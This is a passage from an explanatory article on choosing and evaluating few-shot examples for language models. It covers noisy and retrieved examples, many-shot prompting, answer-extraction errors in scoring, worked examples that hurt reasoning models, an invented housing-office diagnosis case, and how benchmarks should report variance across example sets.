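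The two columns use different problems, so results should be compared only within each column. The noisy example raised accuracy on the noisy problems by 4.4 points and made little difference on ordinary ones. When the example's solution was a short program, the gain on altered problems was larger, from 54.4% to 62.2%. The worked solution leaves out the peaches, which shows the model that some of the numbers in a problem may be unnecessary.

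An instruction can have much the same effect. Accuracy on the altered problems was 77.8% with the clean example and a sentence telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information. Using the noisy example as well raised accuracy to 78.1%.

Cleaning should make the examples resemble the test items, even if that leaves them less tidy. Suppose a shop strips the signatures from the emails in its example pool, but customers' new emails still have them. The examples no longer show that a signature should be ignored, so the model may do worse than it would with the original emails. It is safest to run the same cleaning program on the examples and the test items. If the test items can't be cleaned safely, it makes sense to leave similar clutter in some of the examples, with outputs that correctly ignore it.

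The direct evidence for this is old and comes from arithmetic, but the experiments with edited film reviews described earlier suggest the same for most models. The advice applies only to inputs, because wrong outputs in the pool don't help a model even when its users make many mistakes.

More recent models still get distracted. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on 11 datasets with extra text beside each test item. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, averaged 77.8 on clean items, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat and 48.0 with a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Similarly, Shi and colleagues had found that, with the clean example, accuracy was 80.7% when the extra sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on the problem's topic. A filter that removes only obviously unrelated text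 will therefore miss the most distracting kind. Lee and colleagues didn't put noise in few-shot examples, so their results don't show whether matching would help these models.

### Replacing retrieved passages with short evidence

Irrelevant text is hard to avoid when a system retrieves long documents for every question. An example may then contain several pages of insurance policy, of which two sentences decide the case. Monajatipoor, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence*, an October 2026 paper, replace the passages in the examples with short evidence:

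1. For each labelled case, a language model reads the question and the retrieved passages and writes a brief list of the relevant findings. It doesn't see the correct label, so it can't tailor the list to the answer.
2. For each test item, the system selects the eight labelled cases that share the most words with it. Each example contains the question, the short evidence, the label and, where available, the passage that an expert marked as decisive.
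3. The test item keeps its raw passages. The model must first write its own short evidence and then give the label and the supporting text.

The examples don't match the test items here, but this is consistent with the advice above. The model has to turn the raw passages into short evidence before it decides, and the examples match that evidence.

The main comparison is with the same number of examples without the short evidence. These are the accuracies for GPT-5.5:

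| Task | No examples | Examples without short evidence | Examples with short evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial results | 91.2% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Insurance requests (synthetic) | 74.0% | 66.5% | 99.5% |
| Insurance appeals | 74.1% | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| Scientific claims | 70.0% | 73.0% | 81.0% |

On the insurance requests, the model did worse with examples that gave only a question and a label than with no examples. Adding the evidence to those examples raised accuracy by 33 points. Another method, whose examples gave a written rationale instead of the evidence, scored 99.0% on the same task, so most of the gain on this task seems to come from showing some step between the request and the decision rather than from the evidence format in particular.

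The baseline examples in that table contain no raw passages, so the gains don't measure the benefit of removing them. Only the rationale method kept the passages in its examples, and only on two tasks. The short-evidence method beat it by 0.6 points on clinical trials and by 3.0 on scientific claims. The scientific claims test has 300 items, so the difference there is about nine claims. The two methods' examples also differ in what else they contain. Monajatipoor and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of shorter text from that of the added step.

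Summaries written by a model can also introduce errors. When the examples had the short evidence but not the experts' passages, accuracy on insurance appeals was 79.2%, lower than with the experts' passages alone. On scientific claims, a summary that is too general can omit the detail that shows whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. One trial found that a treatment reduced nausea but increased bleeding, and the claim was about bleeding. A summary that mentioned only the benefit would have been accurate but wouldn't have helped to judge the claim.

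## Whether example choice still matters for stronger models and longer prompts

GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once. Some models released since 2024 can process more than a million, which leaves room for thousands of examples. Newer models can also do many tasks from an instruction alone. Either change could make the choice of examples less important.

Example choice may matter less in longer prompts because the effects of individual examples average out. If each example shifts the score independently, with a standard deviation of σ, the average shift from k random examples has a standard deviation of σ/√k. Going from 4 examples to 256 would then cut the spread between random sets to an eighth. But averaging can't remove a fault that most of the pool shares, and it helps only if the model can make good use of a long prompt.

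### Early results with many examples

Pecher, Srba and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning*, compared 23 selection strategies and developed a method that combines the best of them. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on five-class text classification. With one example per class, their method beat random selection by up to 4 points. They conclude that selection matters most when examples are few or the data is noisy, and that its benefit becomes negligible at about 30 to 40 shots.

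In that last figure, a shot means one example per class, so 30 to 40 shots are 150 to 200 examples. The figure also fits methods that update a model's weights better than it fits prompting. With examples in the prompt, the advantage of selecting them disappeared only after accuracy had dropped. The two oldest models, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, did best with 20 to 25 shots and fell back to about their one-shot accuracy with 50. The three newer models gained little after five shots and also got worse at 50 or more. Pecher and colleagues suggest that the prompts had become too long for the models. If so, the selection strategies scored alike because none of the prompts worked well, and the result is not a good reason to stop selecting examples.

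Models that can read much longer prompts allow a better test. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. They compared a fixed random set of examples with four alternatives: the examples most similar to the test item, a varied set, examples ordered from easy to hard, and hard examples only.

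| Task | Comparisons with random selection | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 72 | 2 |
| Summarisation | 36 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 48 | 3 |
| Classification | 60 | 13 |

Selecting examples produced a significant gain in only 18 of the 216 comparisons, and a few of those would be expected by chance. But translation and summarisation had three runs per condition, compared with ten for the other tasks, so the tests could easily miss small gains there. In classification, selection helped in more than a fifth of comparisons.

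The gains over random selection were small on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro's mean score was 0.574 with random examples and 0.586 with whichever alternative scored best on each dataset. The order of the examples made almost no difference. Selecting examples by similarity helped when the prompt held few examples, but the advantage shrank as the prompt grew.

The quality of the examples still mattered. For datasets too small to fill the prompt, Baek and colleagues had Gemini write 3,000 extra examples and rate them. On reasoning tasks, the average score was 0.650 with the original examples, 0.666 with unfiltered extra ones added, and 0.696 with only the better-rated half added. On translation, the unfiltered examples didn't help, but the filtered ones raised the score from 0.553 to 0.571.

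Wrong outputs did little damage when they made up less than about 25% of the examples. Above that, scores fell noticeably, especially on hard tasks such as translating English into Bemba or Ewe. Scores also tended to fall once the examples filled more than a quarter of the model's context window. The researchers repeated examples when they ran out of new ones, so duplication may have contributed.

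### Checks from 2025 and 2026

In long prompts, a fixed random set of examples is practical because the system can process it once and reuse the result for every test item, whereas a new set for each item means processing thousands of tokens again. Random selection therefore became the usual choice, although *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes that few researchers had checked whether it was the best one.

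Two other studies found room for improvement. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that two simple strategies consistently beat random selection on Gemini Pro and Flash, and matched or beat the best existing method while needing as little as a tenth of the computation to run. *Refract ICL* (2025) reports significant gains from its method, particularly on Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models that had shown little benefit in the 2024 tests. The earlier result therefore applies only to the four alternatives tested.

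Chung and colleagues found that prompts filled with worked solutions behave differently from prompts filled with labeled examples. On classification tasks, accuracy rose steadily as they added examples, and order mattered little. On mathematics problems and questions about detective stories, models without special training for reasoning, even Llama 3.3 70B, gave unstable results and often got worse with more examples. Accuracy also varied more with the order of the worked solutions as their number grew.

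Choosing examples by similarity did not reliably help on these tasks either. Averaged over five models, the most similar examples beat the least similar ones on Banking77, the bank-customer task, but did worse on all three reasoning tasks. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods.

Chung and colleagues also tested order on GPT-5.2, a commercial reasoning model from OpenAI. They turned each example into an embedding e and treated the ordered list as a path. The turning angle at example i is

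θᵢ = angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

and a smooth order has a small total angle. They arranged the same examples in a smooth order and in one with deliberately sharp turns, keeping similar examples near each other in both. These are the accuracies on geometry problems:

| Worked examples | Smooth order | Abrupt order |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80.4% | 72.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| 64 | 76.8% | 76.3% |
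| 128 | 75.1% | 74.5% |

Order could therefore still matter for an advanced model, at least when the prompt held 16 or 32 worked solutions. The researchers designed the abrupt order to perform badly, so the gap between two random orders would usually be smaller. On these problems the effect faded as the prompt grew, while the spread for the open models did not. On number theory, the gap stayed between about 2 and 3 points at every prompt length tested.

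### Stronger models and answer extraction

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked examples still help strong models solve mathematics problems. They used 1,319 school problems from GSM8K and 5,000 competition problems from MATH. In every prompt, with or without examples, they instructed the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box, such as `\boxed{6}`.

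The large gain that examples first appeared to give on GSM8K came from the scoring. Common evaluation tools, including OpenCompass, took the last number in the output as the answer. Without examples, a model might box its answer and then keep writing. In one case, the model correctly boxed 6, but the program recorded 12, the last number in the text.

When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed number, zero-shot accuracy rose above every few-shot score. They had corrected only the zero-shot scores, so they then applied the same change to all prompts. They gave each model eight examples, chosen at random, by similarity, or by one of five more elaborate methods, some of which favour diversity.

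For most of the stronger models, few-shot accuracy was no better than zero-shot accuracy, whichever method chose the examples. In tests that varied the number of examples for Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, the best few-shot results on GSM8K were only about 0.2 points above zero-shot, a difference of two or three problems. On MATH, nearly every selection method gave lower accuracy than using no examples.

Some weaker and older models still gained significantly from examples, including Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B. Size alone doesn't explain which models benefit, since Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without examples and the much larger Llama 2 7B did better with them.

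#### What the examples taught

Cheng and colleagues replaced the examples with "xxx" in stages to see which parts mattered. They kept the original last-number scoring, so these tests measured whether the program could find a correct answer.

| Text replaced with "xxx" | What remained |
|---|---|
| Question | Worked solution and closing answer |
| Question and solution | "So the answer is …" |
| Everything | Nothing informative |

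Accuracy fell with each step and returned to the zero-shot level with everything masked. The closing phrase alone still raised the score, even though it contained no mathematics. It showed the model how to finish, which made the last number in the output more likely to be the model's answer.

In a second test on three Qwen2.5 models, Cheng and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the examples, shuffled the words, or masked every word. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, especially for the 72-billion-parameter model. Examples with more sophisticated solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally worked better than ordinary ones but rarely beat zero-shot prompting by much. The researchers suggest that strong models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

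Examples can change which problems a model solves even when its accuracy stays almost the same. Llama 3.1 8B got 91 GSM8K problems wrong both with and without examples, 92 only without them, and 91 only with them. The study covers only mathematics and instruction-tuned models. The researchers left out base models because, in preliminary tests, they often repeated themselves or didn't follow the instruction.

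#### The same scoring problem in 2026

Answer extraction can still distort results for new models. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (November 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested methods in which a model reviews past attempts at a task and writes advice for future ones. As a simple baseline, they also put three randomly chosen worked solutions in the prompt.

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Gemma 4 E4B scored 67.7% without examples and 77.9% with three. However, the model often failed to box its answer. When a second model extracted the answers from the outputs marked wrong, the score without examples rose to 91.1%. Extraction failures had therefore lowered that score by at least 23 points, more than twice the gain from the examples. The study gives no rescored result for the prompt with examples, so the gain may have come entirely from better formatting.

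### Worked examples that harm reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five of them: three Qwen3 models and two that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each test question, they retrieved similar problems from a collection of 114,000, with high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell for all five models on both tests:

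| Test | Loss with one example | Loss with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | About 6 to 16 points | Up to 35 points |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 1 to 5 points | 4 to 8 points |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a 6-point loss is about two problems. But chance is unlikely to explain losses in every model on both tests. The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also got worse, even though the examples were in the style they had learned from.

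Wang and colleagues describe two ways examples can mislead a model. In one, the model copies from an example that only looks like the test problem. In their illustration, the example asks for two four-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8, and its solution splits the digits into groups that sum to about 18. The test problem asks about eight-digit numbers that use the same digits and are divisible by 22. The model copied the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each sum to 18.

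This is a weak illustration because the model's conclusion is correct. The digits sum to 36, and only an equal split makes the number divisible by 11. The model borrowed this step without deriving it.

The other problem is a failure to transfer a useful strategy. One example turned a rule about neighbours into a list of forbidden pairs. The test item had 16 chairs and a rule that no chosen chair may have chosen chairs on both sides, so the model needed a similar list of forbidden groups of three. Instead, it banned any two neighbouring chairs, which is a much stricter rule. This is a clearer error than the first, though single cases can't show how common either problem is.

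#### Using the examples indirectly

The researchers separate the model's working z from its final answer y. With test item x and example set D,

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

so the examples can mislead the model at either stage. A simple fix is to let the model write its working with the examples present, then remove them before it answers. This worked better than an ordinary one-shot prompt but still not as well as using no examples.

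Their fuller remedy, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the example's solution away from the new working as well:

1. The model compares the example's question with the test item and lists similarities and differences.
2. It reads the example's solution and notes which techniques should carry over.
3. It works on the test item using only those notes.
4. It answers from the test item and its own working.

An extended version adds rounds in which the model checks and revises its working. These are the gains over using no examples:

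| Model | Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Extended | +12.0 points | +4.8 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Extended | +6.7 | +3.5 |

With the basic version of the method, GPT-4.1 improved from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gained 2.7 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The method needs several model calls per question, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation. Wang and colleagues report that it also beat other ways of using extra computation, so computation alone is less likely to explain the whole gain.

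#### Why another study found gains

Chung and colleagues found that reasoning models improved when given more worked examples. On geometry, Qwen3 14B rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128. This comparison starts at 16 examples, so it doesn't show whether using examples is better than using none. Wang and colleagues also used only similar examples, which did worst in Chung and colleagues' reasoning tests. Both results could therefore be right, although the studies used different problems and very different numbers of examples.

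It's also unclear how much the models learned from the solutions. Chung and colleagues kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first example:

| Model | Solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Correct | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | All copied from the first example | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Correct | 66.2% | 73.1% |
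| Qwen3 14B | All copied from the first example | 67.0% | 70.6% |

They take the lower scores with 128 copied solutions as evidence that the models use the reasoning in the examples. That may be true, but most of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain, and about half of the larger model's, remained when nearly all the solutions belonged to other problems. The questions, the answers or the number of examples must account for the gain that remained.

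### When long, correct examples do worse than none

The three worked solutions in the context-engineering study raised scores in 7 of 15 combinations of model and task and lowered them in 8. On a task that involves finding the name between two others in a list, Qwen3 8B rose from 31.3% to 46.1%, while Ministral 3 8B fell from 62.0% to 49.5%.

Ministral's largest losses were on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues compared random examples with retrieved ones, which came from problems the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. These harder problems had much longer solutions.

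| Examples | Average prompt length | Accuracy | Outputs that answered an example instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% | – |
| Three random | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| One retrieved | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Three retrieved | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |

With three long examples, Ministral usually answered one of them instead of the test item. This accounts for most of its errors, so the 26.5% is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Marking the test item more clearly might help more than finding better examples. The comparison between one and three retrieved examples changes both the length and the number of questions in the prompt, so it can't separate their effects.

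In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the quality of the examples high while varying the length of the prompt. They wrote a new version of each test problem that needed the same solution process, and checked the answers by majority vote. Using the matching version as an example worked much better than using no examples or unrelated ones. They then lengthened the prompt by repeating that example or adding unrelated ones. In both cases, accuracy rose further at first but eventually fell below the score with no examples.

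They conclude that length alone can cause the loss, since every repeated example was correct and relevant. Repetition itself may have caused some of the loss, because models are more likely to copy repeated text. But accuracy also fell when they added unrelated examples, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

### Where the choice still counts

Example choice still matters when a model must learn an unfamiliar format or labelling rule from the prompt, because a poor set can leave out information it needs. Different example sets will often give similar scores if the model already knows the task and the answer format.

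| Setting | Effect of the choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of short, labelled examples | Usually small | Mostly Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B |
| Familiar mathematics, strong instruction-tuned models | Small; no examples often work as well | Open models with up to 72 billion parameters |
| Few examples | Often a few points, sometimes far more | Mostly open models with under 30 billion parameters |
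| Small or older models | Often large | Many tasks and models |
| Unfamiliar formats or labels | Often large | Mostly formal notation and classification |
| Long worked solutions | Can be large, and examples can do harm | Open reasoning models and GPT-5.2 |

Example choice probably still matters for base models, but the evidence for recent ones is thin. Most tests of example selection since 2024 use instruction-tuned models, and the early results for base models come from the GPT-3 period.

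No single number of examples is safe for all small instruction-tuned models. Dikaios and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B did best with one example on all three of their inference tasks, while Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15. Gemma's scores changed little with the number of examples. Llama's scores on QNLI fell with more examples, so using Gemma's best setting would have lowered them.

Examples still matter for strong models on specialised tasks. In insurance tests by Monajatipoor and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did worse with plain examples than with none, though the experiment varied what the examples contained rather than which cases they came from.

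## How to test whether the prompt caused a near-chance score

A near-chance score can come from the model, the examples or the scoring program. To find out which, a tester can change one thing at a time and see whether the score moves. Checks that reuse saved outputs make sense to run first, because they need no new model runs. The table lists the checks in that order for a balanced task with two labels.

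| Check | Sign of a fault in the prompt or scoring | Meaning of the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the raw outputs | The program rejects correct answers | The answers really are wrong |
| Count each predicted label | One label dominates, so label bias is likely | Label bias is unlikely to be the cause |
| Calibrate or move the threshold | Accuracy rises, so the model was separating the items | The probabilities hold no usable information under this prompt |
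| Remove the examples | Accuracy rises, so the examples do harm | Weak evidence of a missing ability, and almost none for a base model |
| Redraw the example set | Some sets do well, so the original one was poor | All the sets share a fault, or the model lacks the ability |
| Reorder the original set | Some orders do well | Order isn't the main cause |
| Clean the text and rerun | Accuracy rises, so repeated or irrelevant text did harm | The removed text wasn't the cause |

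A score far below chance is a different sign. It usually means that the model separates the two classes but swaps their labels.

### An invented case

A housing office wants a model to sort tenants' messages into "urgent" and "routine". It uses an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt with three examples of each label. Besides the example pool, the office has 1,000 labelled messages, half of them urgent. It puts 500 in a development set and keeps the other 500 unseen as a test set. On the development set, the model gets 255 right (51%). Random guessing usually gets between 46% and 54% right on 500 messages like these.

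The staff print the full prompt and read 50 of the outputs that the program marked wrong. The *CLI Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used evaluation library, lists one option that prints the first few prompts and another that saves the model's predictions. The staff find answers such as "Urgent: no heating", which the program rejected because it accepts only the bare label. Accepting such answers adds 15 correct answers and raises the score to 54%, which is still within the range expected from guessing.

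Raw outputs can reveal other faults. In preliminary tests for *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a benchmark on data from physics experiments, models sometimes repeated the examples' answers instead of solving the problem. The researchers then made sure that the examples' answers differed from the test answers, so that copying couldn't earn points. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluation bodies, warns of refusals, misread instructions and models that run badly because of a wrong chat template or overly compressed weights. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores. If the model also scores far below the published result on a familiar benchmark, the examples are probably not the cause.

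Next, the staff count the answers:

| Correct label | Model answers "urgent" | Model answers "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent (250 messages) | 245 | 5 |
| Routine (250 messages) | 225 | 25 |

The model answers "urgent" 94% of the time, so label bias is the likely reason for the low score. The example set has three of each label, so the bias can't come from an unequal count. For unbalanced sets, *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) has a useful comparison, a "mode baseline" that always gives the most common answer among the examples. A model that scores no better than this baseline may only be copying that answer.

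The label probabilities show whether the model can tell urgent messages from routine ones despite the bias. In 71% of all pairs of one urgent and one routine message, the model gives the urgent one the higher probability of "urgent", compared with 50% for guessing. The best threshold gives 65% accuracy, which is slightly inflated because the staff chose the threshold on the same messages. The comparison of pairs avoids this problem because it needs no threshold. Moving the threshold recovers only part of the lost accuracy, so the examples may also be making the two classes harder to separate.

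The model scores 72% with only an instruction and no examples, which is strong evidence that the examples do harm. A low zero-shot score would have been harder to interpret, because when Liang and colleagues varied the number of examples, some models scored 0% with none and clearly better with one. The exception was a news summarisation task, where nearly all models did better without examples.

The staff then draw ten new sets from the pool, again with three examples of each label. These average 74%, with a spread of 9 points and a range from 57% to 86%. Ten random orders of the original set score between 51% and 60%. In this case, the choice of examples therefore matters much more than their order.

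Comparing the weak sets with the strong ones, the staff notice a footer, "Sent from the tenants' app". In the original set, it appears on all three urgent examples and on none of the routine ones. The pool is a few years old and only half its messages have the footer, but nearly all recent messages do. The staff remove it from the pool and the development set and rerun the same prompts. The original set now scores 80%, and the other ten average 82% with a spread of 3 points. Only the footer has changed, so it explains most of the failure. Someone might have spotted it by reading the printed prompt at the start.

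Finally, they stop changing the procedure, draw ten more sets from the cleaned pool and use the 500 test messages for the first time. Average accuracy is 81%. The model can sort these messages well, and the 51% came mainly from an unlucky set of examples and, to a small extent, from answer extraction.

### How many example sets to average

An average over several example sets is uncertain because both the sets and the test items are samples. For M random sets, all run on the same N items, the standard error is roughly

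√(set variance / M + item variance / N)

The set variance is the square of the spread between sets. For an accuracy of p, the item variance is about p(1 − p). With 60% accuracy and 500 items, the items alone give a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 points. The table adds two spreads, 10 points and 2.25 points. The second is the average that Li and colleagues measured for selection.

| Spread between sets | Example sets | Test items | Standard error |
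|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 500 | 10.2 points |
| 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 500 | 3.8 |
| 2.25 | 1 | 500 | 3.1 |
| 2.25 | 10 | 500 | 2.3 |

When the spread is large, using ten times as many test items barely reduces the error, but using ten times as many example sets reduces it by more than half. When the spread is small, most of the remaining error comes from the items. The housing office's result of 81%, from ten sets with a spread of 3 points, has a standard error of about 2 points.

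*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the formula with terms for other choices, such as the model that judges the answers, and for prompts that suit some items better than others. Messing studied differently worded prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to example sets drawn at random from a pool. In simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed without allowing for the choice of prompt and judge.

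With a limited budget, adding questions can be more useful than adding prompt wordings. On the MMLU exam questions, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. It was better to add wordings only after the questions ran out. Running the same prompt three times on each question was the worst choice, with an error 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the recommended plan.

The formula also needs an estimate of the spread, and an estimate based on only a few prompts is poor. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives an example with simulated ratings from four prompts. The estimated variance between prompts was 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Repeated runs of each prompt agreed closely, but that agreement doesn't show how much the prompts differ.

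Which sources of error matter depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work by the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Uncertainty from the choice of questions matters only for the second. Similarly, if the housing office plans to use one fixed prompt, it needs to know that prompt's accuracy, not how much accuracy varies across other sets of examples. A claim about how well the model does with six examples in general has to include that variation.

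### The best of many prompts

The opposite mistake is to keep trying prompts until one scores well. Suppose a model only guesses, and someone tries 100 independent prompts on the same 100 two-choice items. The best prompt will score about 62.5% on average. The calculation uses

P(best of t prompts gets at least k right) = 1 − (1 − P(one prompt gets at least k right))^t

A single guesser has about a 1% chance of getting 62 or more right. Among 100 guessers, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. A best score of 70 would be much more convincing, since luck would produce it only about 0.4% of the time. With 500 items instead of 100, the expected best score falls to about 55.6%.

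Real prompts are rarely independent. A model may make many of the same guesses under similar prompts, so the best score rises less and the calculation is a fairly strict standard. Using it can change conclusions. Yauney and Mimno tested 18 combinations of model and number of examples on a 100-item task about identifying films from emoji. In 11 of them, the best of up to 200 example sets beat the ordinary chance level but not the expected best score of the same number of random guessers. Their stricter baseline also predicted more accurately whether a chosen prompt would beat chance on new items.

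The problem can arise even when nobody is searching for a flattering result. Qian and colleagues found that taking the highest score over several prompt wordings separated models from chance more clearly than taking the average. Some of this advantage may be inflation, because their chance level didn't account for picking the highest score.

Choosing the prompt on a development set and scoring it once on a separate test set removes this inflation. NAAIMES calls tuning and reporting on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. It suggests using 2 to 5 items to explore by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result.

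Those shares suit large collections better than small ones. With 500 items, the final set would have only 100 to 150, and its standard error could be 4 or 5 points. According to NAAIMES, absolute sizes matter more than percentages. Li and colleagues found that about 250 development items were enough to choose a good order, so an even split of 500 items may work better. The development items must come from the same task as the final ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better on another set than an average random order.

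### True few-shot evaluation

A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the chosen prompt, but it doesn't show how much labelled data the method needed. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that a result isn't few-shot if researchers used hundreds of labelled cases to choose the prompt. If a prompt contains five examples but a researcher chose it using 1,000 development cases, the fair comparison is with a method that trains on all 1,005. Perez and colleagues call choosing prompts with extra labelled cases "tuned few-shot learning", and reserve "true few-shot" for methods that make every choice using only the few examples.

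They tested how well one can choose a prompt under that rule, using nine GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters. The task was to complete 41 types of factual statement, with five examples and an average of 12 candidate wordings for each type. One method was cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts its answer from the other four:

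CV loss = average over the five examples of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other four examples)

The first method selects the prompt with the lowest loss. Researchers averaged the loss over all 120 orders of the five examples so that a lucky order couldn't decide the result. In a second method, minimum description length, the model predicts each example only from those before it.

The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. With the largest GPT-3, it found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

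These results come from old models and concern the wording around the examples, but the argument applies equally to choosing the examples. Part of the gap could also be luck, if the same cases were used both to pick the best prompt and to measure it.

The strict rule doesn't suit every purpose. If the housing office has 500 labelled messages to spare, it has no reason to ignore them when choosing a prompt. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has an ability at all can tune freely and then test on fresh items. The rule matters when someone claims that a model needs only five labelled cases, or compares a tuned prompt with a method that had fewer labels.

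### How benchmarks handle examples

HELM, the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, uses the same five examples for every test item. For classification, these cover as many labels as possible, starting with the most common. Brown and colleagues drew new examples for each item, so their result averages over hundreds of sets and depends less on any one of them. In the formula above, this makes M as large as N. But their method uses far more than five labelled cases in total, so a fixed set better matches the situation of someone who has only five.

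HELM runs each test with three different example sets to measure how much the scores vary. For 24 of 28 models, the median gap between the best and worst set was below 3 points. But on a version of Natural Questions in which the model also reads a passage, the original GPT-3 had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636, and a benchmark that used only one set could have reported any of these. Their standard deviation is 14 points, so even their average has a standard error of about 8 points from the choice of sets alone.

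*EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making models reason more briefly. GPT-4o drafted the examples and people checked them. For each dataset and number of examples, the paper uses one fixed list, word for word, across six models and all the methods, to remove variation from sampling.

Reusing the examples gives two models the same prompt and lets others repeat the comparison. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels any effect the example set has on both equally, but not an effect that differs between them. If one set suits model A and another suits model B, the choice of set can decide which model ranks higher, and a benchmark with a single set won't reveal this.

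HELM's tests of prompt format show how large such an effect can be. These are the accuracies of two models on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions:

| Format | OPT (175 billion parameters) | Anthropic-LM (52 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Options listed, model answers with a letter | 30.9% | 69.6% |
| Each answer scored separately, with a correction for common phrases | 58.6% | 55.8% |

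With listed options, OPT scores close to the 25% chance level and far behind Anthropic-LM. In the other format, OPT is slightly ahead. Anthropic-LM's best result is 11 points higher than OPT's. Both models were in use in 2022, and the test varied the format rather than the examples. The same problem still arises whenever models do best with different prompts, so a comparison that uses identical prompts is repeatable but may not be fair.

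#### Current practice for base models

Evaluations of base models still rely heavily on few-shot prompts, but the number of examples varies. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard, found that one leaderboard used 25, 10 or 5 examples depending on the task, and that different evaluators used 10 examples or none on the same benchmark. It introduced a hand-picked five-shot prompt for each task, with examples from the training data and a balanced mix of answers. These prompts are public and can be reused. A balanced, carefully checked set is less likely to fail badly, but the score still depends on one choice of examples.

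*La Leaderboard* (2025), which covers Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, uses three examples for tasks with complicated prompts, two for simple questions, and none when the format is self-explanatory. In 2026 tests by Qian and colleagues, using several prompt wordings usually gave more informative scores than using one, for both small and larger models.

Trying several prompt wordings doesn't remove the effect of other choices in the test. Qian and colleagues compared two set-ups that both used five examples and took the highest score over several wordings, but differed in how they presented the options, scored the answers and combined the results. The same six Norwegian models ranked in nearly opposite orders under the two set-ups, and the top model in one came last in the other.

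Software defaults can also hide the variation. In lm-evaluation-harness, examples can come from a random draw, the first n cases in a dataset or a fixed list, according to its *Task Configuration Reference*. The default random seed for examples is 1234, so rerunning a test with default settings repeats the same draw. A user has to change that seed to measure the spread.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes using some benchmarks for development and reserving others for testing. The developers didn't run the model on the reserved benchmarks until after its release. Unlike a split within one benchmark, this guards against tuning the model and its evaluation to a familiar collection of tests.

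### What a report should disclose

Common rules for reporting are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presented a draft guide in January 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. For a few-shot score, a reader needs at least the following:

- the exact prompt, with the examples in order, or the pool, seed and selection rule if they change between items
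- the model version, the provider and the settings for generating text
- the number of example sets and orders, with the score for each one as well as the average and the spread
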